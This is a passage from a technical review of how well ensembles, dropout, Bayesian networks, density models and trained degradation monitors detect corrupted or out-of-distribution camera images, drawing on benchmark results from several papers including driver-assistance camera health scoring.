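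The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 corrupted copies. The median shows typical performance, and a quarter of the copies had an error at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
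| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Dropout matched the ensemble on a typical corrupted copy of CIFAR-10, but the ensemble did clearly better on the difficult ones. On ImageNet, the ensemble's upper-quartile error was about a third of the single network's. Ensembles were also the most accurate method under corruption.

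Good calibration on clean data did not ensure good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly shifted images but fell behind other methods as the shift grew. On the advertising data, it did worse than no correction.

A method can be well calibrated and still make inaccurate predictions, so Ovadia and colleagues also reported the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A lower score is better, and both inaccuracy and miscalibration raise it. On corrupted ImageNet the median was 0.667 for the ensemble, 0.733 for the single network and 0.754 for dropout. Dropout was better calibrated than the single network, but its predictions were slightly worse overall.

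Ensembles probably lead because they average their members' predictions. When members predict different classes for a corrupted image, averaging spreads the probability more evenly across classes, so the output confidence falls even if nobody computes the disagreement. An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as one network, but when Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks, calibration did not improve under medium or heavy corruption. They tried ensembles of up to 50 members and found that five gave most of the benefit.

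Variational inference had the most uneven record. On MNIST it was the least accurate method on clean digits but the best by a wide margin on heavily shifted ones, because it was confidently wrong much less often. On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to redesign the network to make it train, and on ImageNet they couldn't get variational inference to work well. They warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST doesn't predict the ranking elsewhere. Variational methods have since improved, and *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) cites work that applies them to large datasets.

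Most of the methods handled wholly unfamiliar content poorly. When the digit classifiers were given images of letters from the Not-MNIST dataset, most methods gave confident answers. The ensemble did best in the DNA test, which mixed known bacteria with unknown ones. But even among answers with at least 90% confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

### Closer to the Bayesian ideal, worse on corrupted images

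Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that a close approximation to the Bayesian average can do worse than an ordinary network on corrupted images. This is evidence against the idea that ensembles work because they approximate that average. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that gets close to the true posterior. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer Bayesian network sampled this way beat an ordinary one by more than five percentage points. Under the heaviest pixelation, however, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

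Their explanation starts with the corners of MNIST images, which are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight attached to it never affects the output during training. The training data give no information about that weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior, and each sampled network has a random weight there. If noise brightens the corner at test time, the network multiplies the noise by that random weight and passes the result on.

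Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes the unused ones to zero, so the network ignores noise in the corners. An ensemble is made of ordinary networks, so it ignores this noise too. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any linear pattern that holds in all the training images, such as two pixels that always sum to the same value. Noise tends to break such patterns, and it was among the corruptions that hurt the Bayesian networks most. A prior that keeps the weights small in these directions restored much of the accuracy, but not under every corruption.

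These results may look different when the goal is to detect bad input rather than to stay accurate. Sampled networks with random corner weights should disagree more on an image with noisy corners. Ensemble members that all ignore the corners stay accurate but give no sign of the noise. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Izmailov and colleagues mainly measured accuracy. If it is right, making a system more robust to a corruption tends to make it worse at detecting that corruption.

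### Telling the network how noisy its input is

Some sensors can estimate their own noise, and a system could pass that estimate to the network. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, tested whether the network's uncertainty would respond to it. Their networks took two inputs, the data and a noise map of the same size, and processed them in separate layers before combining them. The map contained random values with standard deviation $\sigma$, the supposed noise level. A network that used the map properly should have become less confident as $\sigma$ rose.

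They trained the networks at one noise level and tested them at others. One task was to sort points into two interlocking crescents, with $\sigma = 0.2$ in training and up to 2.0 in testing. Another was to sort the small greyscale pictures of clothes in Fashion-MNIST into ten classes, with $\sigma = 0.1$ in training and up to 0.3 in testing.

- The ordinary network became badly miscalibrated on the crescents as $\sigma$ rose.
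- Monte Carlo dropout barely responded on either task. DropConnect, a variant that zeroes weights instead of activations, barely responded either.
- Direct uncertainty quantification, which uses one network and measures how far an input lies from the centre of each class, changed little on the crescents. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich did not test it on the clothes.
- Flipout, a more stable way to train a variational network, lost confidence on both tasks. It was also the least accurate method on the clothes, at 85.9%.
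- Ensembles of five lost confidence on both tasks. On the clothes they had the largest drop of any method, and their calibration error changed little.

In a third test, the networks fitted a wavy curve. The ensembles' predictions spread out as $\sigma$ rose, but the paper's text and captions contradict each other on whether Flipout responded.

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich then trained the networks for the crescents on several noise levels at once. When the training set included five levels, most methods produced nearly the same high confidence whatever the noise map contained.

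That outcome makes sense because, as the paper describes it, only the noise map varied and the data stayed the same. The noise level therefore had no bearing on the right answer, and training rewarded the networks for ignoring it. A network that had seen only one noise level was probably reacting to unfamiliar numbers in its second input. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how strongly each method reacts to strange inputs than of whether it can use a reading from the sensor. Testing the latter would require making the data noisier by the amount the map indicates.

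The comparison was also somewhat unfair to dropout. In the clothes network, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich applied dropout, DropConnect and Flipout only to the last block of layers, so the layers that processed the noise map were the same on every pass, while the ensemble members differed throughout the network. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that dropout's predictions on shifted data are less uncertain when only the last layer uses it.

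### Uncertainty about weights and uncertainty about sensors

A more basic objection to using any of these methods to check input is that the spread over weights describes what the training data left undecided, and no distribution over weights represents the camera's condition, such as a dirty lens. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS* (2026), a paper on driver-assistance cameras, accordingly treats uncertainty caused by the sensor separately from the uncertainty that Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles estimate.

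In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues that ensemble disagreement doesn't reliably measure uncertainty about the model either. If all the training examples come from clear weather, they can't reveal a hidden fact that affects the right answer only in fog, however many there are. A few examples from fog would reveal it. Young built an abstract version of this problem in which the true uncertainty about the hidden fact was 0.368 nats, and trained ensembles of eight small networks on it. Disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

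Disagreement among the eight networks collapsed because they all learned to give both labels even odds, which was the best available answer. Their total entropy remained high, so output confidence would still have given a warning. The foggy post is a worse case because total entropy is low too.

Young's collapse result applies when training pins down a single best answer. Ordinary deep ensembles are closer to the opposite situation, in which many weight settings fit the data perfectly. For linear models of that kind, Young shows that the variance of the members' predictions for an input $x_\star$ is

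$$\alpha^2 \,\|P_N x_\star\|^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights, and $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input that lies in directions no training example covers. Young objects that the engineer chooses $\alpha$, so the variance could be far above or below the true uncertainty. That is a good reason not to use the variance as a measure of uncertainty. But changing $\alpha$ multiplies the variance of clean and corrupted inputs by the same factor, so it can't change which of them has the higher score. In this simple model, a corruption that pushes an image in unfamiliar directions raises the variance, and that increase is enough for an alarm.

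The usual reply to the objection is similar. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines the hippocampus on brain scans, points out that a poor image also differs from the training images, and that the ensemble's members may disagree more if the size of that difference varies between them. Only experiments can show how often it does vary.

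In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three copies of a network that marks brain tumours on scans, and tested them on corrupted scans from 271 patients not used in training. Two of the corruptions, blur and a bias field (a smooth unevenness in brightness common in magnetic resonance imaging), did noticeable harm. Under the strongest bias field, a single network's average uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while its calibration error rose by about 25%. Disagreement among the three networks rose by 23% under the bias field and by 31% under blur.

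The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which is in squared units. A 23% rise in variance means that the typical distance between the networks' probabilities and their average grew by about 11%, which is roughly twice the single network's response rather than almost five times. Shet and colleagues also didn't report how well disagreement separates corrupted scans from clean ones, and a rise in average disagreement could be too small to flag an individual patient's scan.

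*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an AUROC for detecting degraded input to networks that classify facial expressions. At the highest severity of corruption, a single network's accuracy fell from 85% to 61%. Averaged over five corruption types, the detection AUROC was 0.699 for ensemble disagreement and 0.663 for a single network's confidence. Among the three types with separate figures, the advantage of disagreement was largest for pixelation (0.111) and smallest for blur (0.034). Disagreement still ranked the clean face as more suspect than the corrupted one in about 30% of pairs.

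### Larger networks disagree less

Disagreement within an ensemble tends to shrink as its networks grow. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks to read digits, making the networks progressively wider. Accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement fell, both on digits and on pictures of clothes and house numbers, which were not in the training data. He hypothesizes that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts, so separately trained copies disagree less. Other explanations remain possible.

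Lower disagreement doesn't necessarily make a worse alarm. As the networks got wider, disagreement separated digits from clothes slightly better, because it fell on the digits too. Kirsch notes that an earlier study found that separation got markedly worse on CIFAR-10, so the effect seems to depend on the data. An engineer who replaces the networks in an ensemble with larger ones should at least set the alarm threshold again.

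Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the same trend in language models. Making the models ten times larger reduced disagreement by between 17% and 37%, depending on the model family. The part of the error that disagreement doesn't reveal fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of what remained. Rewarding members for differing did increase disagreement, but the individual members got worse by nearly as much as the ensemble gained.

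### What the extra predictions cost

The table follows the cost estimates of Ovadia and colleagues for a method that makes $k$ predictions per image.

| Method | Computation per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 pass | 1 network |
| Ensemble | $k$ passes | $k$ networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | $k$ passes | 1 network |
| Variational inference | $k$ passes | 2 numbers per weight |
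| Last-layer methods | 1 pass, plus $k-1$ repeats of the last layer | about 1 network |

Dropout takes less storage and training time than an ensemble, but it isn't necessarily faster to run. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 dropout passes per image against ten for the ensemble, although they found little benefit beyond about five passes. Ensembles are slow to train. Shet and colleagues stopped at three tumour networks because each took about 29 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is impractical for most uses, since even the small networks that Izmailov and colleagues sampled took hours on eight processors.

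Repeated passes are a particular problem in a car. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the network needs 15 milliseconds per pass, one processor can complete only two passes per frame. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) avoids repeated passes for this reason and uses a network that predicts its own variance in a single pass.

Several shortcuts reduce the computation that ensembles and Bayesian networks need. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around a trained network's weights without retraining it, but requires a very large matrix that engineers have to approximate. Packed-Ensembles, included in the *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) software library, fit several small networks inside one and let them share computation. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) builds an ensemble by removing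 different parts of a vision transformer. On corrupted ImageNet images, this ensemble averaged 56.5% accuracy, against 57.1% for a full ensemble. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 36.8% against 36.0%, with the same Brier score.

Those figures describe the averaged prediction, however. Training the members together for part of the way takes less compute and can preserve the quality of the average while weakening the disagreement between members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models this way, then let them continue separately. According to the curve they fitted, members that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully independent members would show, and members that separate with 10% of training left lose about 82%. Members that share most of their training are also likely to share more of their mistakes.

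## Can a check on the input itself spot bad data?

A check on the input, or input monitor, can spot many kinds of degradation, and it works best when engineers have trained it on degraded images. It scores the image, or the features the network extracts from it, without relying on the network's answer, so it could still flag the post in fog that every member of an ensemble mistakes for a pedestrian.

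Some input monitors apply a general formula for image quality. Others measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, or estimate how probable the image is. The rest are networks trained to recognize degradation.

### Image quality scores

Image quality scores predict how good a picture will look to people. A no-reference score does this without a clean copy to compare it with. Two of the best known, BRISQUE and NIQE, subtract the local average from each pixel and divide by the local contrast. In most undamaged photographs the results follow much the same bell-shaped curve, and blur and noise change its shape. BRISQUE turns the shape into a score with a model fitted to people's ratings, while NIQE needs no ratings and measures how far the shape is from that of undamaged photographs.

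Becker and colleagues tested BRISQUE on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, after corrupting the images at five severities. Its AUROC for detecting degradation was 0.747 at the mildest severity and 0.825 at the heaviest, a decent result for a 2012 formula that uses no neural network. The entropy of the brightness values did much worse, at 0.546 and 0.597. The runway check that Dario and colleagues tested uses entropy as one of its measurements.

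Newer quality scores use neural networks, but they don't always do better. One of them, ARNIQA, had an AUROC of only 0.602 at the highest severity. When Becker and colleagues instead measured how far ARNIQA's internal features lay from the average for clean photographs, the AUROC rose to 0.857, so the features contained information about the degradation that the quality score barely showed.

Image quality scores can also miss a dangerous fault. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* points out that a small smear can hide a pedestrian while hardly changing the statistics of the whole image.

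### Distance in feature space

A monitor can also use the features that the perception network has already computed. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers run the training images through the network and record the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, along with a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary together. A new image $x$ with features $e(x)$ gets the score

$$d(x) = \min_c \,\bigl(e(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \bigl(e(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

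Suppose there are two independent features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A difference of 2 units from the average on the first feature adds $(2/2)^2 = 1$ to the distance, while a difference of 0.5 units on the second adds $(0.5/0.1)^2 = 25$. The distance therefore depends on how unusual a difference is, not on its raw size. The simpler nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest stored features from the training set.

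Li and colleagues object that distance measures whether the features are unusual, not whether the image comes from a different distribution. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and no distance formula can separate images whose features are the same.

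Even when the features differ, the difference may be hard to find among all the others. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the few directions that best separated ordinary images from one particular unfamiliar set. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in a vision transformer, the directions that worked for one unfamiliar set made it harder to detect others, so an engineer who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar input will appear can't choose the directions in advance.

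The same problem probably explains an apparent conflict over degradation. Ramos and colleagues could detect compression and sharpening from the features of CLIP-type encoders. But Becker and colleagues measured the distance from clean photographs in the features of several CLIP-based quality models, and the AUROC was only about 0.42 to 0.56. A trained probe can pick out the few directions that carry image quality, whereas a plain distance adds up all directions, including the many that describe content.

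The features of an object detector, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, gave better results. At the heaviest severity, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.746 and the nearest-neighbour distance 0.789. Two other feature scores were higher, at 0.859 for GRAM, which measures how features vary together, and 0.862 for a comparison of activation histograms. The two distances may have scored lower because they used features averaged over the whole image, which smooths away the fine texture that blur and noise affect most.

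### Density models prefer plain images

A density model learns the probability distribution of its training images. It assigns a density to each new image, and the monitor rejects the image if that density is too low. Christopher Bishop proposed this as a safeguard for neural networks in 1994, and the idea became attractive again when networks learned to generate realistic images.

One type of density model, the normalizing flow, converts an image into a vector $f(x)$ through a series of reversible steps. Training makes these vectors follow a simple bell curve $p_Z$. The density of the image is then

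$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z\bigl(f(x)\bigr) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the last term accounts for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around $x$.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. The flow assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per colour value and the test images 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. An image of a single uniform colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per colour value.

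Two other types of density model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five separate flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to simple pixel statistics. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they sit in the middle of the distribution. When the researchers moved the pixel values of ordinary images closer to mid-grey, the likelihood went up. Fog also reduces contrast, so a camera monitor that rejects only low-likelihood frames might rate a foggy frame as more normal than a clear one.

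Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined how flows assign likelihood in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. The usual kind of flow hides part of the image at each step and predicts it from the rest. The better the prediction, the higher the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in almost any picture, so a flow trained on clothes could predict the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit very well. Large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict. Blur should also raise the likelihood, because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike.

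Kirichenko and colleagues also proved that the training objective can't rule this out. For any density model and any finite set of other images, there is another model that gives the training images exactly the same density and the other images an arbitrarily high density. Both models have the same training likelihood, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn with the given architecture.

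### A blank image in 3,072 dimensions

In high dimensions, it is normal for a model to give its highest density to images it never generates, though this seems contradictory. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) showed this with a bell curve in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*.

Take $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image. Put the centre of the bell curve at a blank grey image, and let each value vary independently around grey with a standard deviation of 1. If $\|x\|$ is the distance from the centre, the log density is

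$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi)$$

The log density is highest at the centre, the blank image, where $\|x\| = 0$. But $\|x\|^2$ is a sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so for a random sample it is about 3,072. The sample therefore lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ units from the centre, and its log density is about $3072/2 = 1{,}536$ nats lower than that of the blank image. This distance hardly varies between samples. Its standard deviation is about 0.7, and the chance of a sample landing within 50 units of the centre is less than one in a trillion.

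Samples almost never fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. Halving the distance to the centre, from 55.4 to 27.7, raises the density by a factor of about $10^{500}$, but it shrinks the volume of the sphere by a factor of $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so the loss of volume far outweighs the gain in density.

Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed rejecting images with unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. For a single image, their test is

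$$\bigl|-\log p(x) - H\bigr| > \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, and resampling of held-out images sets the threshold $\epsilon$. In the bell-curve example, the left side is 1,536 for the blank image and rarely more than 120 for a genuine sample. In experiments with real density models, the test solved several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one type of model to another.

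One weakness is that the test can't distinguish images with similar densities. If blur raises the likelihood and noise lowers it, a frame with both could have a nearly normal likelihood. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the idea of a typical set is hard to extend from simple distributions to general ones, such as the distribution of natural images.

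*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) offers a related explanation that covers diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. Simple images can vary in fewer directions than complex ones. A model might put nearly all its probability on a thin sheet, representing complex images, and one millionth of it on an even thinner line far away, representing simple ones. If the narrow directions are ten million times narrower than the wide ones, the density on the line is ten times that on the sheet, yet the model would almost never generate a point on the line.

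Their monitor accepts an image only if it has a high density under the model and can vary in many directions under that model. It matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same density models. The comparisons tested unfamiliar content, but blur also reduces the ways an image can vary, so the extra check might help detect blur too.

### Unfamiliar content and degraded content

Most research on OOD detection has tested monitors on new content, such as house numbers in place of animals. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) points out that far less has dealt with changes in how the camera records a familiar scene. Monitors that do well on one kind of change don't necessarily do well on the other.

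Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows detected unfamiliar content much better when trained on the features of an ImageNet classifier instead of raw pixels. A flow trained on the features of celebrity portraits separated the portraits almost perfectly from house numbers and CIFAR-10 images. Becker and colleagues tested whether flows on classifier features could detect degradation. At the mildest severity, every version performed at chance, with AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.499. At the heaviest, AUROCs ranged from 0.615 to 0.736, and flows on features from early layers, which process fine detail, scored best.

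This wasn't quite a fair test of flows in general, because Becker and colleagues averaged the features over each image first. Flows mainly model how neighbouring pixels relate, which makes them worse at recognizing content but could help them detect a faulty camera.

Viviers and colleagues used that tendency in a monitor called CovariateFlow. It blurs an image slightly to get a coarse version $x_L$, subtracts this from the original to get the fine detail $x_H$, and models the density $p(x_H \mid x_L)$, which describes what fine detail normally goes with a given coarse image. Sensor noise adds detail that doesn't fit, while blur removes detail that should be there. The monitor combines the likelihood with a measure of how steeply the likelihood changes around the image. Viviers and colleagues report that it accurately detects the standard corruptions of CIFAR-10 and of a 200-class version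 of ImageNet.

A uniform change in brightness is a harder case for this design. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes $x_L$ but leaves $x_H$ unchanged, so the monitor would have to detect that the detail is unusual for a scene of that brightness.

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake. If it measures only blur and noise, it will pass a sharp photograph of an airplane to a classifier trained only to recognize cats and dogs.

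### Training a monitor on degradations

Becker and colleagues designed a monitor to ignore the content of images. A small network attached to an object detector learns to arrange images by how they are degraded.

The monitor takes features from several layers of the detector, because mild corruption mostly affects the early layers while severe corruption reaches the later ones. For each layer, it compresses the features and combines them across the image, giving more weight to informative regions. It then joins the results and turns them into a single vector $z$ of length 1.

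For training, a program degrades clean photographs with random chains of operations. A chain might consist of blur, then JPEG compression, then a colour shift. It contains at most one operation from each group, in random order and at random strengths. Two different photographs that go through the same chain form a matching pair, and training pulls their vectors together while pushing other vectors away. For a matching pair with vectors $a$ and $b$, the loss is

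$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(a,k)/\tau}}$$

Here $k$ runs over all the other vectors in the batch, including $b$, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly training penalizes near misses. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two photographs show different things, so the network can't match them by content and has to use the degradation.

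The program also creates some deliberately difficult training cases by cropping the middle of a degraded image and enlarging it to full size. This loses some resolution but keeps most of the content, and the monitor must learn to tell the enlarged crops from the originals.

To turn the vectors into an alarm, Becker and colleagues keep a running average $\mu$ of the vectors of clean training images. The score of a new image is its cosine distance from that average:

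$$S(x) = 1 - z(x)^{\top}\mu$$

An image whose vector is at 60 degrees to the clean average, for example, gets a score of 0.5. Engineers set the alarm threshold using only clean images, based on the share of false alarms they will accept. The monitor adds only 0.67 milliseconds to a detector pass of 4.87 milliseconds.

### How good is it?

The table gives AUROCs for detecting degradation in corrupted COCO images. The monitor, the trained classifier and most of the feature scores use the detector YOLOv10-m. Detector confidence comes from RetinaNet, whose confidence gave the best score of any detector output at severity 5. The flow uses features from a separate classifier.

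| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation monitor | 0.886 | 0.898 | 0.971 |
| Classifier trained on clean versus degraded | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.902 |
| Activation histograms | 0.644 | 0.778 | 0.862 |
| GRAM | 0.639 | 0.778 | 0.859 |
| BRISQUE | 0.747 | 0.791 | 0.825 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.659 | 0.721 | 0.789 |
| Detector confidence | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.777 |
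| Mahalanobis distance | 0.629 | 0.703 | 0.746 |
| Normalizing flow, early layers | 0.497 | 0.551 | 0.736 |

The monitor performs best at every severity, and results were similar with three other detectors. Detector confidence is a poor indicator of bad data at low severities, partly because it depends on there being objects to detect. If heavy fog hides everything, the detector detects nothing, just as it would on an empty street.

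But most of the competitors were not trained on degraded images, while the monitor was trained almost entirely on them. To test how much this mattered, Becker and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to tell clean images from degraded ones, using the same detector features and the same chains of degradations. This classifier accounts for about 86% of the monitor's lead over the best OOD score at severity 1, and about 36% at severity 5. So training on degraded images explains most of the monitor's advantage when the corruption is mild, and the special training method matters more when it is severe.

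Much of the remaining advantage seems to come from the enlarged crops. Without them, the monitor's AUROC at severity 5 falls from 0.971 to 0.915, close to the classifier's 0.902. The classifier apparently trained without such crops, so it isn't clear whether the monitor benefits from how it arranges images or just from extra training on images that have lost resolution.

The test corruptions also resemble the training ones. Becker and colleagues took the two sets from different collections with different settings, but both include blur, noise and JPEG compression. The tests show that the monitor can handle new versions of familiar faults, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle a completely new kind.

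Image content, however, makes little difference to the monitor. It was trained on everyday photographs, yet it separated clean from corrupted versions of road and drone images with AUROCs of at least 0.828. Clean images from several collections ended up close together in its feature space. This makes the monitor useful in new places, but it also means it probably wouldn't flag the airplane. A system that also has to catch unfamiliar objects needs a separate check for them.

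### Missed faults and false alarms

Average scores hide some failures. On darkened images, the monitor performed at about chance for the first four of five severities, with AUROCs between 0.489 and 0.506, then reached 0.981 at the fifth. A likely reason is that ordinary photographs vary a lot in brightness, and a slightly darkened street looks like a street in the evening. The monitor's training included changes in brightness, so a lack of such examples doesn't explain the result. Its AUROC was only 0.550 on the mildest spatter, which imitates drops on a lens, but above 0.999 on Gaussian noise at every severity.

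The score isn't a reliable gauge of severity either. For Gaussian noise, the average distance from the clean images tended to shrink as the noise got heavier. The distance rose with every increase in severity for only 5 of 19 corruption types in the standard set. An engineer could use the score to detect a problem, but not to decide how much to slow the car.

The monitor would also be less useful in practice than an AUROC of 0.886 suggests. If the threshold lets 95% of clean images through, the monitor misses 26% of degraded images at severity 1 and 9% at severity 5. At that threshold, a camera running at 30 frames per second would still trigger an average of 1.5 false alarms per second with clean images. The monitor checks each frame separately, so a practical system would presumably wait for several alarms in a row.

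None of these figures measures whether the detector's answers are right. However, across 120 combinations of corruption and severity, the ones that the monitor detected more easily also tended to reduce the detector's accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This pattern holds across types of corruption, so it doesn't show whether an alarm on a particular image means that the answer is wrong.

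### Real weather

Real weather is harder to detect than computer-generated corruption. Becker and colleagues tested whether the monitor could separate bad weather from normal conditions in driving images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. They used one version trained on the usual degradations and another also trained on artificial weather.

| Weather in Seeing Through Fog | AUROC without weather training | AUROC with weather training |
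|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| Dense fog | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Heavy rain | 0.788 | 0.867 |

The monitor scored 0.774 on dense real fog, a big drop from artificial fog, where it scored at least 0.987 even at the mildest severity. The real images were also fairly clear cases. The researchers had checked the rain images by eye and removed doubtful ones, such as scenes with a wet road but no visible rain. On light snow from another dataset, DSERT-RoLL, the version without weather training scored 0.513, close to chance, while the version with weather training reached 0.810.

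The artificial benchmark makes the task easier because it compares clean and corrupted versions of the same photographs, so only the corruption differs. The weather images show different scenes under different lighting, and the fog or snow may affect only part of the frame. Results on artificial corruption are therefore best read as an upper limit on what to expect outdoors, although scores for dense fog in DSERT-RoLL were 0.910 without weather training and 0.973 with it.

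### Why the monitor sits in a separate branch

Becker and colleagues chose a separate branch for detecting degradation, rather than training a single network to do this and find objects, because the two tasks need conflicting features. A good object detector should find the same pedestrian in a sharp image and a blurred one, so training rewards it for ignoring the blur that a degradation monitor has to detect.

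They tested the conflict on a small version of COCO. When they retrained the detector's features only to recognize degradation, it became much worse at finding people. Training on both tasks together, with the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{detection}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{degradation}}$$

recovered much of that loss, but the detector remained less accurate than one trained on detection alone. With a separate branch, the detector keeps its full accuracy.

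### A health score for driver-assistance cameras

The monitor in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, a 2026 paper by Shiva Aher, is meant for advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). It takes a single colour image and produces more than an alarm. For each of 12 faults, such as fog, glare, motion blur and a blocked lens, it estimates how likely the fault is and how severe, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also draws a map of the unreliable parts of the image and computes an overall score, the Global Sensor Health Index (GSHI):

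$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1 - s_i)^{w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the severity of fault $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight that Aher set according to how dangerous the fault seemed. A blocked lens has the highest weight, 1.84, and JPEG compression the lowest, 0.76. A score of 0.9 or more counts as healthy and a score below 0.6 as critical. At a severity of 0.3, compression alone gives a score of $0.7^{0.76} \approx 0.76$, which is degraded, and a blocked lens alone gives $0.7^{1.84} \approx 0.52$, which is critical.

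Multiplying the terms lets one serious fault dominate the index. If the lens is completely blocked and nothing else is wrong, the index is 0. A simple average over the 12 faults would still give a health of 0.92.

Aher trained the monitor on images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, with artificial faults of known severity. Some faults were fairly realistic, such as fog that used estimated distances to fade far-off objects more than near ones. On test images made in the same way, the index was off by 0.064 on average. But the correct values came from the same formula, with the same hand-chosen weights. The result shows that the monitor can recover the simulation's settings, but not whether the index matches the danger on a real road.

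Aher also tested whether the index falls before a detector fails, raising the severity of each fault in steps of 0.1 and running a YOLOv8 detector on the same images. An index below 0.8 counted as a warning, and a loss of 20% of the detector's original accuracy counted as failure. For seven of the 12 faults, the warning came first, by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. The lead was 0.10 for motion blur, 0.50 for fog and 0.90 for compression.

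These leads are measured in severity, not time, so if mud covers the lens between one frame and the next, the driver gets no advance notice. A long lead isn't always good, either. With compression, the warning came at a severity of 0.1 or less, but the detector didn't fail until the maximum. The monitor also raised a warning for each of the other five faults, although the detector never reached the failure level. An engineer might reasonably call some of these warnings false alarms.

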